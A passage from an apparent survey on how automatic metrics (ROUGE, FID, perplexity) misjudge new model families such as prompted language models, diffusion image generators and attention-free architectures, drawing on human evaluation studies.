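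Goyal and colleagues also computed ROUGE on 500 older test articles from each dataset, while the annotators judged summaries of recent articles. Strictly, then, nobody showed that ROUGE scores and human judgments differed on the same summaries. The difference in articles is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap on XSum, but it makes the size of the family offset impossible to calculate from these figures.

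BRIO had the same two advantages with ROUGE that phrase-based translators had with BLEU. It had learned from the references of the dataset it was tested on, so it had picked up their usual length, phrasing and choice of facts. Its developers had also trained it to give higher probability to candidate summaries with higher ROUGE scores, which optimised it directly for the metric. T0, whose many training tasks included both datasets, scored between BRIO and GPT-3, which was given only the instruction.

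### Metrics that use no reference

Several metrics compare the summary with the article rather than with reference summaries. They should avoid misranking models if imitation of the references were the only problem. Some use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and others generate questions and check whether the answers from the article and the summary match.

On XSum, six of the seven reference-free metrics that Goyal and colleagues tried ranked GPT-3 first, as the annotators did. The metrics failed mainly on CNN/DailyMail. Nobody could have known in advance on which dataset the metrics would be right, so the paper correctly concludes that neither reference-based nor reference-free metrics can reliably evaluate GPT-3 summaries. But this conclusion understates how well the reference-free metrics did on XSum.

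Goyal and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Some of the metrics scored summaries without references, but their developers had trained them on reference summaries, so they treated that style as correct. The rest had no such training, but researchers had tested them only on the output of fine-tuned models.

A larger study supports the second reason, although it did not include prompted models. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine datasets in which people had marked whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles. It sorted the summaries by the generation of model that produced them: models that predate the transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models), early transformers, and the best fine-tuned models, such as BART and PEGASUS. It then tested nine factual accuracy metrics on each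 generation and scored them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of a metric's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing gives 50%.

On CNN/DailyMail, the nine metrics averaged about 73% on summaries from the oldest generation of models and 60% on those from the newest. QAFactEval, a question-answering metric that was the best of the nine on the oldest summaries, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. One of the four ChatGPT-based metrics fell from 71.0% to 48.0%, which is no better than guessing. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the models' mistakes, from obvious ones such as repetition to subtler ones.

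Tang and colleagues chose a new cut-off score for each metric, dataset and generation, so a family offset alone cannot explain this drop. If a metric had scored all new summaries 10 points too high, the new cut-off would have corrected for it. The metrics had become worse at separating good summaries from bad ones within the new generation, which recalibration would not fix.

Earlier studies had missed the problem because they pooled summaries from different generations of models. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from the oldest generation, so a metric could score well overall mostly by catching errors that current systems no longer made. On XSum, however, most of the metrics that did not rely on ChatGPT were slightly more accurate on the newest generation than on the oldest.

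### A change of systems that ROUGE survived

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, published two years before the GPT-3 study, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) asked whether conclusions about metrics still held for neural summarisers. The standard validation data came from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) competitions of 2008 and 2009. Bhandari and colleagues collected new human scores for 25 recent systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Eleven systems were extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and fourteen were abstractive (they write new ones).

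On the TAC data, the best metrics were MoverScore, which compares numerical representations of words, and JS-2, which compares how often each word pair occurs in the two texts. But on the new extractive systems, both had a system-level correlation of only about 0.1 with human scores. ROUGE-2 was better than every other metric on the abstractive systems and on the full set of 25 systems, by a statistically significant margin.

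However, the study changed the dataset as well as the systems. TAC summaries cover several documents and have several references each, while CNN/DailyMail summaries cover one article and have one reference. The data are not enough to determine which of these changes hurt MoverScore and JS-2.

The method of human scoring may also have made ROUGE look more accurate. The researchers split each reference into short facts, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which of those facts a system's summary contained. One reference, about a football match won by Bayern Munich, yielded 13 facts, and BART's summary covered seven of them. BART's summary also named the stadium and gave a goalscorer's age, but these details did not raise its score because they were not in the reference. Both this procedure and ROUGE reward agreement with the reference. The annotators in the GPT-3 study chose the summary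 they preferred, so they could reward a good choice of facts even if no reference contained them.

Even with this advantage, ROUGE had trouble when the pool mixed types of system. When Bhandari and colleagues tested only abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human scores, even among the best few. When they tested extractive and abstractive systems together, the correlations of all the metrics fell as they narrowed the pool to the top systems, and some became negative. Both results would make sense if the metrics favoured one type of system over the other, relative to human scores. Correlations also often fall when the remaining systems are close in quality, but that would have affected the abstractive group as well. The evidence is only suggestive, because the smallest pools had so few systems that the researchers did no significance tests.

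### Were the references simply bad?

A simpler explanation for GPT-3's low scores may be that ROUGE measures similarity to the reference summaries well enough, but the references themselves were poor. The CNN/DailyMail references are bullet-point highlights. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) note in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* that annotators give these highlights low marks for coherence, though they may suit a news website.

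*References Matter* (2025) scored the original CNN/DailyMail highlights as if they were a system's output, comparing them with ten additional summaries that crowd workers had written for each of 100 articles. On word-overlap metrics, the highlights scored worse than nearly every automatic system in the comparison, including systems from 2017 to 2019. If the crowd workers' summaries are a fair standard, systems tested on CNN/DailyMail had been scored on how closely they matched highlights that were worse than their own output.

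Better references help ROUGE agree with human ratings. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) paid freelance writers for new summaries of articles from both datasets. Annotators rated the best language model's summaries about level with the freelancers'. ROUGE-L correlated only weakly with the annotators' ratings of the systems when it used the original XSum references, but much more strongly when it used the freelancers' summaries.

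So poor references only partly explain the offset that favours BRIO over GPT-3. On their own, they would add error to every system's score. The offset also requires a model family trained to imitate them. A fine-tuned model gains an advantage over a prompted one because it has learned to reproduce the references' particular faults and habits.

The ROUGE-L scores suggest imitation, since BRIO seems to have matched the reference more closely than people normally match each other. When *References Matter* scored each human summary of the 100 CNN/DailyMail articles against the other human summaries of the same article, the average was 28.5. GPT-3 scored 24.7 and BRIO scored 31.4, though the comparison is rough because the articles and the number of references differ. On two other datasets the human averages were 27.5 and 24.9, far below BRIO's 41.0 on XSum.

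Metrics can be unreliable even with good references. *References Matter* also used GUMSum, a set of 48 documents in 12 genres, each with five summaries that people had written under careful guidelines. Three annotators rated these summaries and those of four language models, without knowing which were which. They chose Claude 3.5's summary as the best of the nine for 17% of documents, compared with an average of 9% for each human summary. On every metric, scores for single summaries had little or no correlation with the human ratings, and adding references did not help. This may be partly because the four models' average ratings differed by less than half a point on a five-point scale, which left little difference for a metric to detect.

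### Summarisation metrics in 2025 and 2026

ROUGE is still the default metric for summarisation. *References Matter* found that 79% of the summarisation papers at three major conferences in 2023 and 2024 used it. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, came next with 44%.

Most datasets have one reference per article, and the choice of that reference can change the result. The researchers ranked 20 systems on CNN/DailyMail many times, each time using one randomly chosen human summary per article as the reference. Two such rankings by ROUGE-L had an average τ of 0.62, which means that about one pair of systems in five changed order between them. For the four language models on GUMSum, the average τ was 0.35, or about one pair in three. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, reached 0.86 in both cases. A ranking that changes with the choice of reference cannot settle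 which of two similar models is better, although a stable ranking can also be wrong.

ROUGE sometimes ranks prompted models as people do. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) asked people to rank summaries by three prompted models, FlanT5, StableLM and GPT-4. The study compared three pairs of models on three news datasets, using four questions such as which summary was best overall or which best captured the main details. In the 36 resulting comparisons, ROUGE-1 picked the same winner as the annotators 28 times (78%), and BERTScore 20 times (56%). ROUGE may have done better here because none of the three models was a specialist like BRIO. However, the 36 comparisons reuse the same summaries, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 independent ones.

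The same experiment showed a limit of ROUGE that changing the references cannot fix. On CNN/DailyMail, people preferred StableLM's summaries to GPT-4's in only 21% of cases overall, but in 76% when asked which summary best captured the main details. ROUGE gives each summary one score regardless of what the reader needs, so its ranking of the two models could not match people's preferences on both questions.

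The evidence against overlap metrics is stronger outside news. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets with human ratings. ROUGE-L did moderately well on news, with a τ of 0.55 on one dataset. But when judging the accuracy of scientific paper summaries, BLEU had a τ of −0.61, so it put about four in five pairs in the wrong order. On patents, three older models earned high ROUGE scores by copying long passages, but annotators marked them down for clarity.

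Most of the data behind these results predate large language models, although Nguyen and colleagues present the results as a failure of overlap metrics on summaries by such models. Only the patent dataset includes a general-purpose prompted model, GPT-3.5, which is one of six systems there. The study is stronger evidence that metrics fail on new subject matter than that they fail on new model families. Metrics that don't use references also have difficulty with new subjects. Dai and colleagues cite results in which such metrics correlated with human judgment at 0.45 to 0.59 on news, but at −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text.

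Summaries of computer code show a pattern closer to the GPT-3 case. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which people judged messages written by language models the best in 78% of cases, ahead even of those written by programmers. The review also reports that traditional metrics agree only weakly with human judgments of such text, while GPT-4's ratings agree well with them.

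Many researchers now use language models as judges instead, usually without references. These judges are better on average, but Oliva and colleagues describe the judges' correlations with human judgment as still low to moderate, with large differences between methods. In the experiment by Shaib and colleagues, GPT-4, given the same instructions as the annotators, agreed with people in 78% of comparisons, the same rate as ROUGE-1. G-Eval, a popular procedure for scoring text with a language model, agreed in 44%.

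## Image generation: Fréchet Inception Distance and diffusion models

There is no single correct picture of a bedroom or a dog, so researchers evaluate an image generator by comparing a large set of its images with a large set of real ones. The usual metric is Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in a 2017 paper about training GANs, then the leading image generators. Diffusion models overtook GANs a few years later, and a large human study in 2023 found that FID ranked many diffusion models too low.

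### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image in a single pass, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

Diffusion models work by removing noise, as Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*. During training, developers add noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Closely related flow-matching models learn a velocity field that leads from noise to images. Some diffusion models generate text instead.

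### How FID works

The researcher first passes about 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through Inception-V3, a classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a dataset called ImageNet. Instead of the predicted category, FID uses the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it, known as features. The researcher then fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions) to each set of features. This requires only the average of each feature, collected in a vector μ, and the variances and covariances of the features, collected in a matrix Σ. With subscript 1 for real images and 2 for generated ones,

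FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations:

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in real images, a generator whose images have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 3 gets an FID of 1² + 0² = 1. A second generator matches the mean, but its images are too alike, with a standard deviation of only 1, so it gets 0² + 2² = 4. FID thus combines realism and variety in one number, and how it measures both depends on what Inception-V3's features capture.

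### The 2023 human study

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected images from 41 models trained on four datasets: CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of ten kinds of object), ImageNet, LSUN-Bedroom and FFHQ (faces). They recruited 1,036 people, at least 25 for each model. After 40 practice rounds, each participant saw 200 images one at a time, half of them real, and judged whether each was real or fake. A model's human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so 50% would mean people could not tell its images from photographs.

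The researchers compared these error rates with 17 automatic metrics. Diffusion models had the highest error rates of any family on CIFAR10, ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom, by statistically significant margins. On FFHQ they were level with GANs, although the study tested only one diffusion model there. The table shows the bedroom results, ordered by FID. The last column shows the same distance calculated with features from DINOv2, the network the researchers recommend instead of Inception-V3.

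| Model | Family | FID | Human error rate | Distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% | 548 |
| ADM-dropout | diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% | 60 |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% | 636 |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% | 240 |
| Unleashing Transformers | transformer | 3.58 | 20.9% | 440 |
| iDDPM | diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% | 166 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% | 230 |
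| Consistency | consistency | 8.27 | 15.5% | 429 |

FID put the three diffusion models in the same order as people did, but it ranked two of them below all three GANs, which is the pattern expected from a family offset. Across ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom, people found the diffusion model more realistic in all 27 pairings of a diffusion model with a GAN. FID agreed with them on 8 of the 27.

The size of the offset probably depends partly on how developers trained the GANs. A Projected GAN's discriminator uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the dataset used to train Inception-V3. This may improve FID more than it improves the images, much as tuning phrase-based translators to BLEU improved their scores more than their translations. StyleGAN-XL, which uses the same technique, had the second-best FID on ImageNet and the lowest human error rate of the 11 models. But this cannot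 be the whole explanation, because FID also ranked the original StyleGAN, which does not use the technique, ahead of DDPM and iDDPM.

Small differences in FID also depend on how researchers prepare the images. When Stein and colleagues shrank the FFHQ photographs with a different resizing filter from the one StyleGAN2-ada's developers had used, that model's FID rose from 4.3 to 5.3, a change more than twice the 0.41 gap between the top two bedroom models.

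### Diversity, rarity and copying

Human error rates measure only realism, whereas FID also improves with variety. The diffusion models' worse FID scores could have been justified if their images were realistic but repetitive. Stein and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. A set of 100 images scores 1 if they are all identical and 100 if they are all completely different. Most of the diffusion models came closer than GigaGAN to the variety of the real photographs, yet GigaGAN had a better FID than most of them.

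For one model, a lack of variety does explain much of the poor FID score, so part of the penalty was deserved. DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model, has a guidance setting that makes images fit their category more closely but also makes them more alike. The researchers ran the model at its usual setting of 1.5 and at 4. People found the images made at 4 the most realistic of all the ImageNet models' images, while FID ranked them last. Within a category, 100 real photographs had an average Vendi score, a measure of variety, of 15.9, compared with 14.2 for images made at 1.5 and 5.6 for those made at 4.

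This model also distorts the correlation between FID and human error rate, which would be −1 for a perfect metric because a low FID should go with a high error rate. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* and got +0.37 for FID on ImageNet. Without the strongly guided model, the correlation is about zero, so FID is still useless as a guide to realism on that dataset.

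The Vendi test covered only ImageNet. For bedrooms, recall gives some indirect evidence about variety. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to a generated one in feature space. With DINOv2 features, it was 0.75 for the diffusion model ADM-dropout and 0.28 for Diffusion-Projected GAN, so the diffusion model does not appear to be less varied than the GAN. However, recall also partly reflects realism.

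Stein and colleagues also checked whether participants had mistaken unusual images for fake ones. On ImageNet and FFHQ, people were no more likely to call a real photograph fake if it was rare. The other two datasets showed a weak relationship, which the researchers attribute to low-quality and computer-rendered pictures among the supposedly real images. They found pixel-level copies of training images only on CIFAR10, so the best models on the larger datasets had not succeeded by reproducing photographs.

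### Replacing the classifier's features

The researchers blame Inception-V3's features. They made heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect the distance, and for faces these parts were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no category for faces, so training on it did little to make the classifier's features sensitive to whether a face looks right. For bedrooms, the heatmaps highlighted a single object in the room. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on more images and more categories, had the same problem.

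Experiments that changed one component at a time support this diagnosis. Stein and colleagues found that replacing the Gaussian formula with kernel distance, which compares the two sets without fitting a Gaussian, hardly changed the ranking of models, while replacing the features often changed it a great deal. They tried eight other encoders (networks that turn an image into features) and recommended DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without category labels.

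Their published scores make it possible to count how many pairs of models each version puts in the same order as people:

| Dataset | Pairs of models | Correct with Inception-V3 (FID) | Correct with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 78 | 72 | 73 |
| ImageNet | 55 | 25 | 45 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 28 | 13 | 27 |
| FFHQ | 36 | 24 | 23 |

Some of these pairs have nearly equal human error rates, so a difference of one or two correctly ordered pairs isn't meaningful. The improvements on ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom are much too large to be explained this way. On those two datasets, DINOv2 also correctly ordered all 27 pairs of a diffusion model and a GAN, compared with 8 for FID.

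Replacing Inception with DINOv2 did not help on faces. The DINOv2 metric ranked LDM, the only diffusion model in that comparison, first of nine, while people ranked it fourth. One model is not enough to show that the metric is biased toward diffusion models. Stein and colleagues also could not reproduce LDM's published FID on faces, so the images they tested may not have been typical of the model.

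DINOv2 may agree more closely with people partly because it gives less weight to variety. On ImageNet, it ranked the strongly guided DiT-XL-2 second even though that model's images were repetitive. This ranking matches the human error rates, but it would be a fault in a metric that is also meant to measure variety.

### Dependence on the new encoder

Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 after comparing nine encoders against the human results, so its good agreement with those results is partly due to selection. Not every modern encoder trained without labels is better than Inception-V3. SimCLRv2 is also such an encoder, but Ristori and colleagues report that the correlation on ImageNet with its features was +0.52, worse than with Inception-V3.

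DINOv2 distances from two papers may not be comparable, because the distance can depend on which version of DINOv2 was used. *GPIC* (2026) compared versions with and without registers, which are extra inputs that reduce artefacts in the features. The versions with registers gave consistently lower distances at three of the four model sizes.

Ristori and colleagues tried to evaluate generators without a pretrained encoder. For each generator, they trained a small classifier to separate its images from real ones, then combined the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels affected its decisions. The combined score correlated significantly with human error rates on all four datasets. On faces, the correlation was −0.90, compared with −0.50 for the DINOv2 distance, but the score did worse than the DINOv2 distance on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The human data came from the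 2023 study, so the results do not cover model families that appeared later.

The most direct evidence on whether changing the encoder simply moves the dependence comes from training models to minimise the Fréchet distance. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a one-step generator, pMF-B, each to minimise that distance under a different encoder. To put encoders on a common scale, they divided a model's distance from the ImageNet training images by the distance of real validation photographs from the same images, so a ratio of 1 means as close as real photographs. They did not use CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, to train any of the copies below.

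| Encoder used for fine-tuning | FID | Ratio with DINOv2 | Ratio with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 10.1 | 23.3 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.81 | 7.5 | 21.1 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.1 | 15.8 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.3 | 10.8 |

Fine-tuning on Inception-V3 cut FID by three quarters but barely changed the CLIP ratio. DINOv2 has a similar weakness. The copy optimised for DINOv2 has by far the best DINOv2 ratio, but its CLIP ratio is worse than those of the copies optimised for MAE and SigLIP2. The SigLIP2 copy may do better on CLIP because both encoders learned from images with text, but that would not explain the MAE copy's better ratio.

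DINOv2 corrected the ranking of the models in the 2023 study, but it does not protect against over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues looked at samples and judged that the copies trained with newer encoders looked better than the copy with the lowest FID. Their human study did not compare these copies with one another, so the table shows how much the encoders disagree but not which is right.

### Newer models

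Yang and colleagues also found that FID now ranks several generators above real photographs. The 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. BAR-L, an autoregressive model that builds an image piece by piece, scores 1.01, and a fine-tuned version of the one-step generator pMF-H scores 0.77. Yet when 17 participants compared grids of nine images and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, they preferred real photographs to the output of all three generators tested, including the fine-tuned pMF-H.

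The choice of encoder can decide the result when comparing models from different families. BAR-L is closer to the training images than RAE-XL, a diffusion model, under Inception-V3, ConvNeXt and CLIP, but RAE-XL is closer under DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP2. Averaging the six ratios puts RAE-XL slightly ahead, with 3.26 against 3.57 for BAR-L, but a different set of six encoders could reverse the order. The study includes no human judgments comparing the two models.

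Such comparisons are even harder when training and evaluation overlap, as many developers now train generators using pretrained encoders. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) tested generators trained with features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and treats only CLIP as a strictly independent check. *AdvFD* (2026) and *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) both train with three encoders and report a separate average over three others. This makes over-optimisation easier to detect, unless both groups of encoders miss the same flaws.

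Users of text-to-image models want a good picture for their prompt, but FID measures similarity to a particular collection of photographs. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older diffusion model, using COCO, a set of captioned photographs. As the number of denoising steps rose from 15 to 50, the images scored better on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, but worse (higher) on FID. Two thirds of the increase in FID lay along a single direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object. The extra steps moved the generated images further towards the simple end, away from COCO.

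FID measured a real difference here, but most users would not regard it as a fault. With DINOv2 features, the largest component of the distance reflected a similar difference, so a new encoder would not solve this problem. Lee and Kim varied the settings of one model, so their result does not show that FID misranks a family of models, and ImageReward is itself an automatic metric.

Video metrics have had a similar problem. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) found that the video version of FID rose only slightly when the researchers badly corrupted the motion in a clip. They traced this to the metric's use of features from a supervised video classifier. Using features from networks trained without labels reduced the problem.

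Lee and Kim call the Fréchet distance the de facto standard for evaluating generative models, and new papers still report FID, often with additional checks. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) and *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) add a DINOv2 distance, and *CorrFlow* (2026) adds ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. *MiniDog* (2026) reports FID for a small text-to-image model, along with scores from two models trained to predict which images people prefer.

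Reporting other metrics alongside FID can change what researchers decide to keep. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) describes a training change that worsened a one-step generator's FID but greatly improved its average ratio across five encoders. A team that tracked only FID would probably have dropped the change.

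## Language modelling: perplexity across tokenisers and architectures

A language model assigns probabilities to text, so researchers can evaluate it without looking at anything it writes. They compute the probability it gives to a text it has not seen in training, and usually report this as perplexity, where lower is better. This method needs no references or human judges.

Two perplexities are comparable only if both models divide the text into the same units and both scores are calculated from its exact probability. Otherwise, an odd ranking is not evidence that perplexity undervalues a model family. Perplexity misranks two models only when their scores are comparable and the one with the better score performs worse. Research on perplexity includes both invalid comparisons and true misrankings.

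### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The program that cuts the text into tokens is the tokeniser. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 16 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 16. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, and perplexity is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per token.

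With the text and tokeniser fixed, perplexity has a strong theoretical justification, which Franca and Tong (2026) set out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*. If P is the true distribution of texts of L tokens and R is the model's distribution, then

ln perplexity = [H(P) + KL(P‖R)] ÷ L

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL(P‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities, R, are from the true ones, P. Since H(P) is the same for every model, a lower perplexity means the model is closer to the true distribution.

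This no longer holds when the tokenisers differ. Suppose two models give a 1,000-byte text the same probability, with a total negative log-probability of 800 bits. The first model's tokeniser splits the text into 200 tokens, so the average is 4 bits per token and the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. The second model's tokeniser splits it into 250 tokens, so the average is 3.2 bits and the perplexity is about 9.2. The second model looks much better only because its tokens are shorter.

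### Bits per byte

The common repair is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokeniser:

bits per byte = total bits ÷ bytes = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (bits ÷ tokens)

Both models in the example score 0.8. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to compare models that read single bytes with models that read ordinary tokens.

Bits per byte does not make scores comparable across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content can take a different number of bytes in different scripts. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi letter three. If a model needs the same total bits for an English sentence and its Hindi translation, the translation will usually get a lower score because it has more bytes.

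Bits per byte also does not remove every effect of the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, so that encoding each token takes log₂ V bits. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenisers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, which is more than the whole score in the example above.

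Bits per byte correctly scores the model and tokeniser together, so it is a mistake to credit the whole difference between two scores to the models. Developers build tokenisers from real text and give common character sequences their own tokens. As a result, even an untrained model assigns more probability to common text under some tokenisers than under others. Schaeffer and Koyejo proved that a metric cannot always give untrained models with different tokenisers the same score if it gives equal scores to equal predictions and its best score only to the true distribution.

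Bits per byte can also be a poor predictor of task performance. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed copies of one 24-layer network that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. The correlation between bits per byte and task scores was +0.02 on a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 on two programming tests, and −0.30 on mathematics problems. A good predictor would have a correlation close to −1. Noise explains some of the weakness, because task scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenisers as between repeated runs. But the grammar test had the weakest correlation despite having the least noisy scores.

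Multiple-choice tests suggest a further reason. The probability a model gives to the correct answer is the total probability it gives to the listed answers, multiplied by the probability of the correct one given that the answer is on the list. Accuracy depends only on the second probability. Across 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenisers came from the first.

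Another proposed fix subtracts the score of a simple model based only on how often each token occurs. Its supporters reported a correlation of 0.989 between this measure and bits per character. When Schaeffer and Koyejo controlled for model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. Larger models do better on both measures, so pooling the sizes had produced nearly all of the agreement. A high correlation across models of different sizes can therefore hide disagreement about which vocabulary is better, which is the choice the metric is supposed to inform.

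### Where perplexity works well

Perplexity is most useful for comparing models that share an architecture, tokeniser and data but differ in size or amount of training. Despite their criticisms, Schaeffer and Koyejo cite evidence that the probability a model gives to correct solutions tracks its success at producing them as training scales up.

Some of the evidence that likelihood tracks benchmark accuracy covers more than one architecture. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested autoregressive models and several diffusion variants at a range of training budgets. It left out three of eleven benchmarks because results on them were indistinguishable from chance or noise. On the other eight, average accuracy rose as likelihood improved. But a larger training budget improves both likelihood and accuracy, so this trend is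 better evidence that the two improve together within each design than that two designs with equal likelihood will be equally accurate.

### Topic models

Topic models, which sort documents by subject, were an early challenge to perplexity. They represent each topic as a list of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers commonly compared them by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to unseen documents, which carries the same information as perplexity. But users often want topics that make sense to a person browsing a collection.

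In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topic models that better predict held-out text also produce topics that people find more coherent. They trained three kinds of topic model on about 8,400 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mix of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that these mixes follow a shared distribution in which topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together more often than others.

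In the first human test, people saw a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, which they tried to pick out. This is easy when the words are "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but close to guesswork when the topic is incoherent. In the second test, people read the title and opening of a document and tried to pick out which of four topics the model had not assigned to it. Eight people did each task.

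CTM generally did worst on both tests, although Chang and colleagues describe it as generally the best at prediction. It had the highest likelihood in only three of the six combinations of dataset and number of topics, but it led in five of the six on a second measure of prediction, the average rank of the words that actually appeared. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, compared with −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSI, which makes its perplexity 4 to 5% lower than theirs.

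The first human test may also have been unfair to CTM. Chang and colleagues note that CTM's topics are often correlated, so the intruder could come from a closely related topic and be harder to spot. Any such effect would be a family offset in the human test, not in the likelihood.

There is stronger evidence that likelihood, which measures prediction, is the wrong measure of topic coherence in general. Models with more topics tended to predict better, but their topics made less sense to people. This also happened when only the number of topics changed, so the problem isn't mainly one of comparing model families.

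### Recall in models without attention

Architectures that replace attention provide a clearer test of perplexity. A transformer's attention layers can access every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. State-space models, such as Mamba, compress the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, and gated-convolution models mix them using filters that do not depend on the text. Both kinds need less computation on long inputs, and by 2023 some had perplexities close to those of transformers.

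Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 such models and transformers on the Pile, a large text collection. They separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. For example, if "Tim Rice" has already appeared, the next "Tim" makes "Rice" easy to predict. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a word pair that had appeared earlier in the same text but was rare in the training data. These made up 6.4% of all tokens. The table shows perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters.

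| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |

RWKV's overall perplexity is only 4% higher than the transformer's, but on recall tokens it is nearly twice as high. The logarithm of perplexity is an average over tokens, so the difference between the two models splits into two parts:

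0.064 × (1.34 − 0.69) + 0.936 × (2.35 − 2.36) ≈ 0.042 − 0.009 = 0.033

The large difference in recall has little effect on overall perplexity because few tokens require recall, and RWKV partly offsets it by doing better on ordinary text. On average, tokens that require recall accounted for 82% of the perplexity difference between the transformers and the gated-convolution models. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on these tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

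Perplexity correctly ranked the transformers first in this study, but it made a large difference in one ability look like a small difference in quality.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) found a task that reversed the perplexity ranking of Mamba and Pythia, a family of transformers. Both families were trained on the Pile with the same tokeniser, and Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity on the Pile than Pythia models of the same size. The researchers gave each model a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had at least 70 entries, the smallest transformer tested, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion.

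The transformers were also far better at copying passages. With the words shuffled to make the text harder to compress, the largest Mamba model copied none of the 300-token passages correctly. The two largest models did about equally well at answering questions about short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

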